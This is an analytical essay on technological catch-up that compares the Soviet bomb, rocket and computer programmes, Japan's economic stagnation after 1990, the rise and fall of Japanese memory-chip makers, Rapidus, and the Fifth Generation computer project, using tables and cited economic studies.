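The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Its physicists were excellent, and spies had supplied detailed information about the American bomb. The physicists also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they began. Stalin gave the project first claim on scarce materials and put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge.

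The Soviet Union overtook the United States in rocketry for a few years. Its early nuclear warheads were heavy, so Sergei Korolev's engineers designed a very large missile to carry them. The same rocket could lift a satellite. It launched Sputnik in October 1957, almost four months before the first American satellite, and carried the first person into orbit in April 1961.

The Soviet moon programme failed under the same political system and with many of the same engineers. In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing, but the Soviet leadership didn't approve a competing landing until August 1964. Rival design bureaus fought over money and which engines and fuels to use, and Korolev died in 1966. The N1 rocket had 30 engines in its first stage, and its builders never test-fired the complete stage on the ground before launch. All four launches between 1969 and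 1972 failed, and the government stopped the programme in 1974.

Soviet engineers might have made the N1 work with more time, as Japan and North Korea eventually did with their much smaller rockets. But American astronauts had already landed on the moon six times, and the first landing had earned most of the prestige. A government may give up on a target it could reach if it would gain too little by getting there second.

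### Soviet computers before and after the decision to copy IBM

Soviet computing also began close to the frontier. Sergei Lebedev's team near Kyiv had a small electronic computer, the MESM, running by late 1950, about two years after engineers in Manchester ran the first program stored in a computer's own memory. Lebedev's next machine, the BESM, entered service in Moscow in the early 1950s and was among the fastest in Europe. At Moscow State University, Nikolai Brusentsov developed a more unusual machine, the Setun, which did its arithmetic in base three instead of base two. A factory made about 50 of them.

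Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in 1968, was the best of the original designs and performed about a million operations a second. IBM's Stretch had reached roughly that speed in 1961, and the American CDC 6600 was about three times as fast in 1964. Soviet factories kept making the BESM-6 until 1987 and built 355 in all.

Incompatible and poorly equipped machines were a more serious problem for ordinary users than slow ones. Different ministries and institutes developed their own computers, and a program written for one often wouldn't run on another. Factories delivered machines with little software and unreliable storage devices and printers. American customers had faced some of the same difficulties until 1964, when IBM announced the System/360, a family of small and large computers that could run the same programs. A customer who outgrew one model could buy a bigger one without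 rewriting its programs.

In December 1967 the Soviet leadership ordered the development of a computer family comparable to IBM's System/360, and Soviet engineers disagreed over the design. Copying the System/360 would let them use a huge body of existing software, and East German engineers had already begun copying it. Lebedev and Bashir Rameev, the designer of the Ural computers, preferred to work with the British company ICL, which was willing to share its technology. ICL's own System 4 was largely compatible with the System/360, so the choice was partly between copying IBM without its help and learning from a cooperative partner.

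The advocates of copying IBM won, and at the end of 1969 the Soviet Union and several Eastern European allies agreed to build the Unified System, or ES after its Russian initials. The first models appeared in 1972, seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360. These countries also copied American minicomputers and, in the 1980s, personal computers.

Copying helped the Soviet Union make more computers and standardise them. ES production eventually passed 15,000 machines. The most popular early model, the ES-1022, sold nearly 4,000, compared with about 2,900 for the Minsk-32, the main model before it. But the Soviet Union always had far fewer computers than the United States. By the late 1980s it had perhaps a few hundred thousand personal computers, while Americans had tens of millions.

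One can estimate the technical lag by matching Soviet machines with the earliest Western ones of similar speed or design.

| Soviet computer | Similar Western computer | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| MESM (1950) | Manchester "Baby" (1948) | 2 years |
| BESM-6 (1968) | IBM Stretch (1961) | 7 years |
| First ES models (1972) | IBM System/360 (1965) | 7 years |
| Second ES series (about 1978) | IBM System/370 (1971) | 7 years |
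| Elbrus-2 supercomputer (about 1985) | Cray-1 (1976) | 9 years |
| ES-1840 personal computer (1986) | IBM PC (1981) | 5 years |

These comparisons are rough and make the Soviet side look better than it was, because they leave out reliability, storage, software and the number of machines available. Western specialists generally thought the Soviet Union was a few years behind in the 1950s, five to ten years behind in the 1970s, and ten years or more behind in many products by the 1980s.

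### Did copying cause the decline?

Critics of the 1969 decision argue that it broke up talented design teams and condemned Soviet computing to follow IBM. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called it America's greatest victory in the Cold War. Engineers who reverse-engineer someone else's machine learn less about designing their own and inherit the original's mistakes.

In the table, the lag grew from about two years to about seven before the first ES computer appeared, which doesn't support the view that copying started the decline. The shortage of software, incompatible machines and poor storage devices were all reasons for copying, so they can't have resulted from it.

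Original Soviet designs also continued after 1969, which allows a partial comparison. The Elbrus computers, which the military wanted for missile defence, used an advanced design that owed little to IBM. The Elbrus-2 could perform about 125 million operations a second with ten processors, but it came roughly nine years after the Cray-1, which had a similar peak speed with one. Its designers were talented but had to work with Soviet chips, which were slower and less reliable than American ones. If the chips were the main constraint, original mainframes would probably have fallen behind as well.

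This comparison is inconclusive because Elbrus was a military project with few users, and a civilian family of original computers might have attracted more engineers and investment. Working with ICL might also have given Soviet engineers a better understanding of the machines they were building. But copying looks more like a response to an existing lag than its original cause. It then made catching up fully less likely, because Soviet engineers could copy a computer only after it had been released.

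Western export controls made matters worse. From 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. They allowed some sales but refused others, and in 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. The Soviet Union bought restricted equipment through intermediaries, but this was slow and unreliable. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer bound for the Soviet Union.

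The controls can't be the whole explanation, because they already applied in the 1950s, when the Soviet lag was short. They probably mattered more as computers came to depend on integrated circuits. A good team could build a single computer from valves or transistors, but making reliable chips in large numbers required specialised machinery and very pure materials, which the Soviet Union struggled to buy or make.

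Computing also suited central planning less well than the bomb did. The bomb had one customer, a clear test of success and a government that could tolerate almost any cost, while computer makers had to serve thousands of customers with different needs and keep improving their machines. The Soviet bonus system discouraged factories from introducing better models and gave them little reason to help customers use existing ones.

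### Fixed and moving targets

A first atomic bomb and a first satellite are fixed targets. They don't become harder to achieve as the leader advances, so a follower that keeps making progress will eventually reach them, however slow it is. North Korea's first successful nuclear test came, by Hymans's reckoning, 64 years after America's, but it still made North Korea a nuclear power.

The best computers keep improving while a follower copies them. Suppose the leader brings out a new generation every T years and the follower takes c years to copy each one. When a copy first appears, the follower is c years behind. Just before the next copy appears, the follower's best machine is still a design the leader first delivered c + T years earlier. IBM delivered the System/360 in 1965 and the System/370 in 1971, so T was about 6. For the Soviet copies, c was about 7. The ES family was therefore between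 7 and 13 years behind, even though Soviet engineers copied the second generation as quickly as the first.

The follower can shorten its lag by copying faster, but copying alone can't eliminate it. Distillation, in which developers train an AI model on the outputs of a more capable one, can make c very short, but someone has to build the more capable model first. To overtake the leader, the follower must eventually design its own products and improve them faster than the leader does.

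Even a short lag in computing leaves a country far behind. If performance at a given price doubles every two years, a follower seven years behind gets about 9% of the leader's performance for the same money. By comparison, a country seven years behind the United States in income still has about 87% of American income.

Some technologies have both a fixed target and a moving one. A Chinese airliner can meet a fixed safety standard, but it also has to compete with whatever Airbus and Boeing are selling by then. For nuclear weapons, the fixed target is a first bomb and the moving one is the leader's arsenal. When China exploded its first bomb in 1964, the United States had about 30,000 warheads. The success rates for nuclear programmes measure how often states acquired any usable weapon, which is much easier than matching the leader's arsenal.

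The Soviet Union eventually matched the American nuclear arsenal, at great expense. But it didn't pass the United States in number of warheads until the late 1970s, about a decade after the American stockpile had stopped growing.

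## Japan's economy after 1990

Japan came much closer to the American level of income than the Soviet Union did. By Maddison's estimates, Japan's income per person rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to around four-fifths in the early 1990s. The share then fell, and by 2026 it was back to a level first reached in the 1970s. Economists have blamed slow productivity growth, badly run banks, weak demand and an ageing population. For forecasting, the main question is how much of the decline came from falling behind in technology and efficiency, and how much came from having fewer people of working age.

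### Japanese and American incomes

*A Half Century of Trans-Pacific Competition* (Jorgenson, Nomura and Samuels, 2015) estimates output per person and prices in Japan and the United States from 1955 to 2012. Multiplying Japan's relative output at purchasing power parity by its relative price level gives its relative output at market exchange rates.

| Year | Share of US output per person, PPP | Japanese prices (US = 1) | Share of US output per person, market exchange rates |
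|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 16% | 0.58 | 9% |
| 1970 | 51% | 0.69 | 35% |
| 1985 | 68% | 0.87 | 60% |
| 1990 | 77% | 1.28 | 99% |
| 1995 | 79% | 1.75 | 138% |
| 2012 | 65% | 1.34 | 87% |

Measures of Japanese income at market exchange rates and by purchasing power diverged after 1985, when the United States, Japan and three European countries agreed in the Plaza Accord to bring down the dollar. The yen rose from 239 per dollar in 1985 to 94 in 1995. By then the average income at market exchange rates was far higher in Japan than in the United States, but goods and services cost 75% more in Japan, so the average Japanese person could still buy less than the average American.

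The exchange rate later exaggerated Japan's decline in the same way. The yen lost almost half its value against the dollar between 2012 and 2024. Japan's output per person in 2024 was $32,476 at market exchange rates, according to The Global Economy's *Japan*, or 38% of the roughly $85,800 Knoema gives for the United States. This compares with 63% at purchasing power parity in 2026, and with about 7% at the official exchange rate in 1950.

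Other datasets put Japan somewhat higher. A 2000 draft of Hayashi and Prescott's *The 1990s in Japan* (2002) puts Japan at 58% of American output per person in 1970, 86% in 1991 and 74% in 1999. The IMF's figures, which define output slightly differently from those in the table, show Japan passing the United States at market exchange rates in 1987. Japan never caught up with the United States in any of the PPP series.

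### Two slowdowns

Eichengreen and colleagues find two growth slowdowns in Japan, in the early 1970s and the early 1990s. The first was larger, with growth of total output falling from 12.0% a year in the late 1960s to 5.8% in the early 1970s, according to Jorgenson and colleagues. Growth then stayed around 5% for the rest of the 1970s and the 1980s, which was fast enough for Japan to raise its output per person from half the American level to more than three-quarters.

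In the second slowdown, growth fell from 5.3% a year in the late 1980s to 2.0% in the early 1990s and 1.1% in the late 1990s. The drop was smaller than the first, but it ended catch-up because Japan was now growing more slowly than the United States.

### Forecasts that Japan would overtake America

The American futurist Herman Kahn published *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* in 1970, after the Japanese economy had grown by more than 10% a year for fifteen years. Kahn expected Japanese income per person to catch up with America's by about 2000.

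For two decades Japan kept to that schedule. On Hayashi and Prescott's figures, steady progress from 58% in 1970 to 100% in 2000 would have put Japan at 85% in 1991, and it was actually at 86%. Eight years later it was at 74%. (At market exchange rates Japan was still slightly ahead of the United States in 2000, so by that measure Kahn was right.)

*Japan as Number One* (1979), by the Harvard sociologist Ezra Vogel, was more a set of lessons for Americans than a forecast of incomes. Vogel argued that Japan had dealt with the problems of a modern industrial society better than the United States had, and pointed to Japan's schools, low crime, and cooperation between government and businesses.

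By the late 1980s many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. Japanese companies dominated the market for memory chips. In 1989 Sony bought Columbia Pictures and Mitsubishi Estate bought control of Rockefeller Center. Tokyo's stock market was worth more than New York's, and commercial land in Japan cost around ten times as much as in America. The bubble then burst, and share prices fell by about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak. Commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992.

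Regression to the mean would have been a better guide to Japan's growth than the optimism of the time. Japan's output per person grew by about 3.7% a year in the second half of the 1980s. With a world average of 2% and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between growth in one period and the next, the formula that Pritchett and Summers' work suggests gives 2.5% a year for the next decade, so Japan would have almost stopped gaining on America. Actual growth was only 0.6% a year, and Japan fell further behind America, which the formula would not have predicted.

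### What each explanation predicts

The main explanations of Japan's stagnation differ in what should have happened to output per hour of work, and when.

| Explanation | Effect on growth of output per hour | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Slower technical progress or efficiency gains | Lower | Lasts as long as the underlying cause |
| Shorter working week | Little change | A single fall in output, around 1988–93 |
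| Bank support for failing firms | Lower | Builds up as banks support more of these firms |
| Weak demand | Lower for a time | Ends when demand recovers |
| Ageing | Little change | Gradual, and mostly after 1995 |

### Slower productivity growth and a shorter working week

Hayashi and Prescott argue that Japan's main problem was slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP). In their draft, TFP growth fell from 2.0% a year between 1984 and 1991 to 0.3% afterwards. When they put the lower rate into a standard growth model, it reproduced the main features of the 1990s. The model predicts that slower productivity growth raises the ratio of capital to output and lowers returns, because each extra unit of capital adds less to output. The ratio did rise, from 1.7 to 2.2, and the after-tax return on company capital fell from 6% to less than 3%.

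Jorgenson and colleagues find an even sharper break. Japanese TFP rose from 45% of the American level in 1955 to 93% in 1991, then fell to 83% by 2012. It grew by 2.5% a year before 1991 and not at all in the next two decades. American TFP grew by about 0.5% a year in both periods, but it sped up to almost 0.9% a year between 1995 and 2005. In the late 1990s, investment in information technology added 1.0 percentage point a year to American growth, compared with 0.4 in Japan.

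Hayashi and Prescott's other cause is the 1988 revision of Japan's labour standards law to shorten the working week from 44 hours to 40. Most of the change had happened by 1993. In their model, a factory that closes earlier idles its machines as well as its workers, so output falls by as much as hours do, or about 9%. That alone would lower Japan from 86% of American income to about 78%. But a shorter working week can lower output only once, so it can't explain slow growth in the 2000s and 2010s. The fall in output is also an odd kind of failure, since Japanese workers got more free time in return.

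The weakness of this account is that it doesn't explain why TFP growth fell. Hayashi and Prescott suspected that policies subsidising inefficient firms had caused the fall, but they didn't test this with their model.

### Banks and failing firms

When Hayashi and Prescott looked at how Japanese companies paid for their investment, they found little support for the theory, popular in the 1990s, that banks had lost so much money in the crash that they couldn't lend to good businesses. Before 1990, firms had borrowed partly to buy land and financial assets. When bank lending fell, they paid for investment by selling some of these assets and using their own profits. Even small firms held cash and securities worth about 40% of their capital. Lending and job growth were also less closely linked across Japanese cities and prefectures than they had been across American states in 1990–91. These figures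 are averages, so some firms may still have been unable to borrow, and Hayashi and Prescott accept that credit may have been short in 1997 and 1998.

Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, argue that banks did harm by lending to the wrong firms. A bank that admitted a borrower was failing usually had to set aside 70% of the loan's value. If it gave the borrower easier terms instead, it had to set aside at most 15%. Banks short of capital therefore kept insolvent companies, or "zombies", alive and hoped the companies would recover or the government would step in.

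To identify zombie firms, Caballero and colleagues calculated the lowest interest bill that each listed firm could plausibly have had, using the rates that the best borrowers paid. A firm that paid less than that was probably getting a subsidy. They did not use profits or productivity to identify zombies, because industries with many zombies would then have looked unproductive by definition.

By this measure, about 30% of listed firms outside finance were getting subsidised credit in the early 2000s, and they held about 15% of the sample's assets. These firms kept workers whom better firms could have hired, and their extra output pushed down prices, so healthy competitors earned less and had less reason to expand. Caballero and colleagues estimate that the growth in the number of zombies in the 1990s cut healthy firms' investment by between 4% and 36% a year, depending on the industry.

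This is a plausible cause of the productivity problem that Hayashi and Prescott left unexplained. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether the banks were to blame, but their evidence is mostly compatible. If zombie firms had made new projects unprofitable, healthy firms could have chosen not to invest even when they had plenty of money.

Zombie lending is a better explanation of why Japan didn't recover than of why it slowed down. *How many (more) lost decades?* (Betts, 2021) dates the collapse in total factor productivity growth to 1992, when far fewer firms were getting subsidised credit.

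### Weak demand

Japanese households and companies tried to save more and pay off debts after the crash, which left too little spending to maintain full employment. In 1998 Paul Krugman argued that Japan was in a liquidity trap, in which interest rates are near zero and the central bank can't revive spending by cutting them further. Equitable Growth's *The United States Economy Today in the Transpacific Mirror* (2014) also treats high saving as a cause of weak demand, because the money financed government debt and investment abroad instead of new equipment in Japan.

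Falling prices and near-zero interest rates are good evidence that demand was weak. Weak demand can also look like slow productivity growth, because Japanese companies tend to keep their workers when sales fall. Measured output per hour then drops even though the workers are no less capable. The rise in capital per unit of output and the fall in returns fit Hayashi and Prescott's model, but both would also happen if factories were partly idle.

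The period after demand recovered is a better test. By 2018 Japanese unemployment was below 3% and many employers couldn't find enough workers. If weak demand had been the main problem, productivity should have returned towards its old path. But Betts finds that between 2011 and 2018, output per hour grew at only a fifth of its 1980s rate, and TFP at about a quarter. Weak demand probably made the 1990s considerably worse, and years of low investment may have done lasting damage, but it is hard to see how weak demand could directly account for three decades of slow growth.

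### Ageing and output per working-age adult

Japan's birth rate fell below the level needed to replace the population in 1974. Its working-age population stopped growing in the mid-1990s and then shrank. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) argues that much of Japan's apparent stagnation comes from this change.

Between 1991 and 2019, total output grew by 0.83% a year in Japan and 2.58% in the United States. But the number of people aged 15 to 64 fell by 0.54% a year in Japan and rose by 0.91% in the United States. Output per working-age adult therefore grew by 1.39% a year in Japan and 1.65% in the United States, a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point. Japan did better on this measure than France or Italy, and only slightly worse than Canada or Germany. From 1998 to 2019, output per working-age adult grew more in Japan than in the United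 States, by 31.9% compared with 29.5%.

Starting the comparison in 1998 favours Japan because it leaves out the country's worst years. The figures for the two periods imply that output per working-age adult grew by about 1.6% a year in Japan from 1991 to 1998, and by about 2.9% in America. America gained all of its lead in those seven years, when ageing had barely begun to reduce Japan's workforce, and Japan recovered a little of the gap afterwards. Starting in 1991 favours America, because its growth is then measured from a recession year.

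In *Japan is not doing well*, a post on the blog The Money Illusion, the economist Scott Sumner objects that many Japanese people over 65 still work. Their output counts in the total, but they don't count as working-age adults. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that a quarter of Japanese people over 65 were working or looking for work in both 1991 and 2019. But the number of people over 65 more than doubled in that time, so there were many more older workers. Counting everyone up to 69 as working-age widens the gap with America from 0.26 to 0.37 points a year. Measured by output per hour, which covers workers of every age, the gap is 0.27 points. Sumner's objection is correct but doesn't change the result much.

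A more serious criticism, from Betts, is that the improvement in Japan's output per working-age adult in the 2010s came entirely from more people working, not from higher output per hour. More women took jobs and older people retired later, but the share of people in work can't keep rising forever.

Japan also looks better because other rich countries slowed down. Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Causes of Japan's Economic Slowdown*, found that TFP growth fell more in the United States, Britain and France than in Japan between 1995–2005 and 2005–2015.

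### How much was productivity and how much was ageing

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues split output into parts that multiply together. Dividing by population gives

output per person = (working-age adults ÷ population) × (workers ÷ working-age adults) × (hours ÷ workers) × (output ÷ hours).

The growth rates of the four parts add up to growth per person, apart from rounding. The last column of the table is America's rate minus Japan's.

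| Annual growth, 1991–2019 | Japan | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age share of population | −0.62% | −0.03% | 0.59 |
| Workers per working-age adult | 0.74% | 0.17% | −0.57 |
| Hours per worker | −0.61% | −0.04% | 0.57 |
| Output per hour | 1.26% | 1.53% | 0.27 |
| **Output per person** | **0.76%** | **1.63%** | **0.87** |

Japan's GDP per person fell from 86% of the American level in 1991 to about 68% in 2019. About two-thirds of this relative decline came from ageing, and one-third came from output per hour growing more slowly than in America. More Japanese people took jobs, but the average worker put in fewer hours, and these two changes cancelled out. If the working-age share of Japan's population had changed only as much as America's, Japan's GDP per person would have been about 80% of the American level in 2019.

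One-third may be too low an estimate of productivity's share of the ground that Japan lost. In Jorgenson and colleagues' data for 1990 to 2012, slower growth of output per hour accounts for nearly three-fifths of it, and fewer hours worked per person account for the rest.

Ageing explains much of why Japan later fell behind, but not why it stopped catching up around 1990, which was entirely due to productivity. Japanese output per hour rose from 37% of the American level in 1970 to 66% in 1990, a relative gain of 2.9% a year, then fell to 59% by 2012, a relative loss of 0.5% a year. Hours worked per person fell relative to America's in both periods, but they fell faster before 1990. The average Japanese person worked 39% more than the average American in 1970 and 17% more in 1990.

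Some slowing was likely because Japan had fewer foreign technologies left to copy. But countries whose institutions can support the leader's productivity tend to close 2% of the logarithmic gap in output per hour each year. If Japan had kept doing so, its output per hour would have reached about 76% of the American level by 2012. Its output per person would have been about 83% of America's instead of 65%, even with the fall in working hours. The Japanese research institute NIRA adds that the United States, Britain and Canada kept growing faster than Japan after they reached similar incomes, so Japan's wealth can't fully explain its slowdown.

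Output per hour is the best of these measures for judging whether Japan kept up technologically. But a country's total resources depend as much on ageing as on productivity. Japan's total output in PPP terms fell from 38% of America's in 1990 to 26% in 2012.

### A stall near the frontier

Japan was already rich when it stopped catching up. It had reached about 80% of American income and more than 90% of American total factor productivity, whereas the Soviet Union and Brazil fell back from about two-fifths of the American level. Japan should therefore not count as a middle-income stall. Its experience is better evidence about what can happen to a country that has almost caught up, and weak evidence about whether a country at a third of the American level will keep growing.

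The national average also hides large differences between industries. In 2005, excluding parts and materials, Japanese car makers' output cost about half as much as American car makers' output. Japanese farm output and electricity cost nearly four times as much as American. Jorgenson and colleagues conclude that Japan had the most room to improve in industries sheltered from foreign competition. In 2012, only a few Japanese industries were still more productive than their American counterparts.

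## Japanese memory chips and the Fifth Generation computer project

Soviet engineers never caught up with American computers, but Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips in the early 1980s. They lost that lead to South Korea about ten years later. In 1982, Japan's government also began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to overtake the United States in computers by building machines that could reason. The project produced working machines, but hardly anyone wanted them.

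### How Japanese firms overtook American ones

The Japanese firms took the lead in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. A new generation with four times the capacity came out about every three years, from the 1K chip of 1970, which stored about a thousand bits, to the 16M chip of 1991. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes DRAMs from different makers as almost perfectly interchangeable. A follower therefore knew what its next product had to do, and could win customers by making it cheaper or more reliable.

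At first, Japanese firms copied each generation of chip after American firms had released it. By the time they had nearly mastered the 1K chip, the Americans had moved on to the 4K, and the same thing happened with the 16K. The same approach kept Soviet computers at least seven years behind IBM's. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) explains that Japanese firms escaped this lag by working on two generations at once. They developed the 64K chip alongside the 16K and had it ready in 1979, at nearly the same time as their American rivals.

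The government helped through a research consortium for very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology of putting far more transistors on each chip. From 1976 to 1980, the consortium brought together NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba. It cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid roughly two-fifths. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* gives much of the credit for Japan's later dominance to the consortium, especially its work on drawing circuit patterns with electron beams.

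Shin is more cautious. Only 15% to 20% of the budget went to joint laboratories, and some historians think the companies achieved little together beyond the electron-beam equipment. But Shin argues that the consortium led the companies to focus on next-generation chips and better manufacturing. It produced more than 1,000 patents, most of them for small improvements of that kind.

Manufacturing mattered because some of the chips on every silicon wafer don't work. The yield is the share that do:

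cost per working chip = cost per wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield).

Raising the yield from 40% to 60% cuts the cost of a chip by a third. Japanese factories had high yields, and their chips were also more reliable. In 1980 the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers, and found that the best American supplier's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese supplier's.

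Japanese firms also invested more, spending 17.8% of their chip sales on factories and equipment between 1973 and 1978, compared with 12% for American firms. The Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics groups, which could use money from other products to keep building factories during a slump. Most American firms that sold memory chips depended on chip sales and cut investment when those sales fell. IBM was larger than any of these American firms, but it made chips only for its own computers.

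| Japanese firms' share of world sales | Late 1970s | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Under 30% (1978) | 75% (1986) | Close to zero |
| All chips | Under 30% | 51% (1988) | 9% (2022) |

The American share of DRAM sales fell from 70% to 20% between 1978 and 1986. Most American producers, including Intel, gave up the business. (Irwin is the source for the DRAM shares before 1990. Akabane (2026), in *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry*, puts Japan's share in the mid-1980s at only about 50%.)

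### Why Japan lost the lead

Samsung produced its first commercial DRAM, a 64K chip, in 1984. It became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and the largest maker of all memory chips in 1993. South Korea passed Japan in memory chips in 1999.

Many accounts blame a trade agreement that Japan signed under American pressure in 1986. Japan promised to stop its firms from selling chips abroad below a "fair" price and to help foreign firms win 20% of the Japanese market within five years. Akabane argues that the agreement made Japanese firms less competitive by restricting their prices, while Korean firms were free to undercut them.

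In the short run, however, the agreement made Japanese firms richer. DRAM prices normally fall quickly, but the price of the 256K chip rose slightly over the next three years, which gave Japanese producers an extra $3 billion to $4 billion. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. Samsung's memory business lost money in each of its first seven years, and the price floor also helped it survive. But the two governments dropped the price rules in 1991, so the rules can't explain why Japan kept losing ground for the next two decades.

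The market-share target explains little of the decline either. Foreign firms raised their share of the Japanese market by about 11 percentage points, to 20% in late 1992. Japan bought roughly two-fifths of the world's chips at the time, so this gain equaled less than 5% of the world market. Japanese firms' share of the world market eventually fell by more than 40 points.

Akabane puts more weight on personal computers. Japanese firms had specialised in high-quality memory for mainframes, the large computers that companies and governments used, and were slow to switch to the cheaper chips that PC makers wanted. This probably hurt them, but they knew how to make DRAMs and could have competed on cost if they had invested enough.

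Between 1988 and 1991 Samsung spent an average of $396 million a year on DRAM production, 2.8 times the average of the four main Japanese producers, and between 1993 and 2000 it spent 4.7 times their average. It also kept investing during downturns, when equipment was cheap. Factories using 8-inch wafers cost 1.4 times as much as those using 6-inch wafers but produced 1.8 times as much, so equipment cost 22% less per chip. Samsung bought its 8-inch equipment early, during a recession, and got discounts that raised the saving to a third.

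By the late 1980s, most chipmakers expected DRAMs to become a low-margin commodity, so Japanese firms moved money into more specialised chips. Japan's financial crash then made investment harder. Toshiba and NEC also chose a design for the 4M chip that proved difficult to manufacture, and had to change it partway through development. The leading firms had been evenly divided between that design and the alternative, which Samsung chose.

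Samsung's investment is the best-supported explanation for Japan's loss of the DRAM market. Shin's account of why Samsung invested so well relies heavily on interviews with the company's staff, who may have given management too much credit. But the estimates of DRAM spending use data from Gartner, a market-research firm, and the gap in spending is too large to be a matter of interpretation.

Few people expected Samsung to succeed. In the early 1980s a Korean government research institute advised that a country could support a chip industry only if it had more than 100 million people, an income per person above $10,000 and enough domestic demand to use over half of the industry's output. Japan was the only country in East Asia that met all three conditions. The institute had treated the characteristics of Japan, the most recent country to catch up, as requirements for any country that tried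 to follow.

The separation of chip design from manufacturing was another cause of Japan's fall to 9% of all chip sales. In 1987 the Taiwanese company TSMC began making chips that other companies had designed. American firms could then concentrate on design, while TSMC spread the cost of its factories over many customers. Japanese firms kept design and manufacturing together and fell behind in logic chips, which carry out calculations. This change can't explain Japan's loss of the DRAM market, because the leading memory makers, including Samsung, still design and manufacture their own chips.

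NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric eventually combined their DRAM businesses in a company called Elpida. It went bankrupt in 2012, and the American company Micron bought it. According to CSIS's *Japan Seeks to Revitalize Its Semiconductor Industry*, Micron's factories now make Japan's most advanced DRAMs. The largest DRAM maker has been a South Korean company since 1992. All About Circuits reports that SK hynix had overtaken Samsung, its South Korean rival, in DRAM revenue by early 2025.

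Japanese suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials stayed much closer to the frontier than Japanese chipmakers did. In 2021 the suppliers had 31% of the world market for equipment and 48% of the market for materials.

### Rapidus

Japan is now trying to make leading-edge logic chips again. Rapidus, founded in 2022, plans to make 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation in mass production, with technology licensed from IBM. Japan's own logic technology stopped at 40 nanometres, which was advanced in about 2010, so Rapidus is trying to skip several generations.

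By June 2026 the Japanese government had committed 2.6 trillion yen (about $16 billion) to Rapidus, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). In July, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that the company had made a prototype 2-nanometre transistor and had 60 potential customers, but that none had committed to a large order. By November it was reportedly struggling to make working SRAM, the fast memory built into processors (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*).

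Rapidus still plans to start producing standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028. But it has delayed its high-performance AI chips until the 2028 fiscal year or later, Faisal (2026) writes in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, citing Nikkei Asia. Other companies began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in 2025, so Rapidus will be at least two years behind even if it stays on schedule.

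Rapidus may find it as hard to win customers as to make the chips. When Japanese chipmakers caught up in the 1970s and 1980s, they could sell to Japan's own consumer electronics makers, which accounted for 47% of the country's chip demand in 1984. Akabane points out that Japan has virtually no industries that use 2-nanometre chips today, so Rapidus will have to sell mainly to American companies that already buy from TSMC or Samsung.

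### What the Fifth Generation project tried to build

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which had organised the VLSI consortium, also sponsored the Fifth Generation project. Engineers counted four generations of computers, based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and VLSI chips. The project's planners wanted a fifth generation distinguished by its ability to draw conclusions from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Early plans included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

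A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the project from 1982 to 1992 under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. The government spent somewhat more than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million. Japan's main computer companies lent researchers and built the prototypes, but they left the government to pay nearly all the costs, although they had paid more than half the costs of the VLSI consortium. Their reluctance to pay was an early sign that they doubted the project's commercial value.

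Fuchi's team chose logic programming. A logic program lists facts and rules, such as "Aiko is Ken's parent" and "a parent's parent is a grandparent", whereas an ordinary program lists the steps a computer should take. The computer then looks for a chain of rules that answers a question. ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one use of a rule. Computers in 1982 reached between 10,000 and 100,000, and ICOT aimed for 100 million to 1 billion.

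The team planned to reach that speed with parallel machines, in which hundreds of processors work on a problem at once. Logic programs seemed well suited to this because different processors could check different rules, but the processors also had to share results and avoid repeating one another's work. ICOT therefore designed a new language in which a processor that had chosen a rule could not go back and try another. This made parallel programs easier to run, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive.

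### Why the project missed the market

By 1992 ICOT had several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and the fastest could make more than 100 million inferences a second. Its researchers had also written experimental programs for legal reasoning, protein analysis and chip design, as well as a theorem prover that solved some open problems in algebra. The project met the lower end of its speed target, but it came nowhere near building computers that could converse or translate well. Companies showed little interest in the machines, and the ministry gave the software away.

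One reason was that ordinary computers improved so quickly. If a specialised machine starts out s times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary machines get faster by a fraction r each year, its advantage lasts for

ln(s) / ln(1 + r) years.

Microprocessors improved by roughly 50% a year from the mid-1980s, so even a tenfold speed advantage would disappear in under six years. Customers could buy an ordinary workstation that ran their existing programs and wait for a faster one. The American makers of computers specialised for Lisp, another language popular in AI research, lost their market in the same way in the late 1980s.

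Demand also moved away from machines built for logical inference. Businesses had hoped to use "expert systems", programs that apply rules written by human specialists, but these were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Meanwhile, customers were buying personal computers, networks and software with graphical displays, none of which needed an inference machine.

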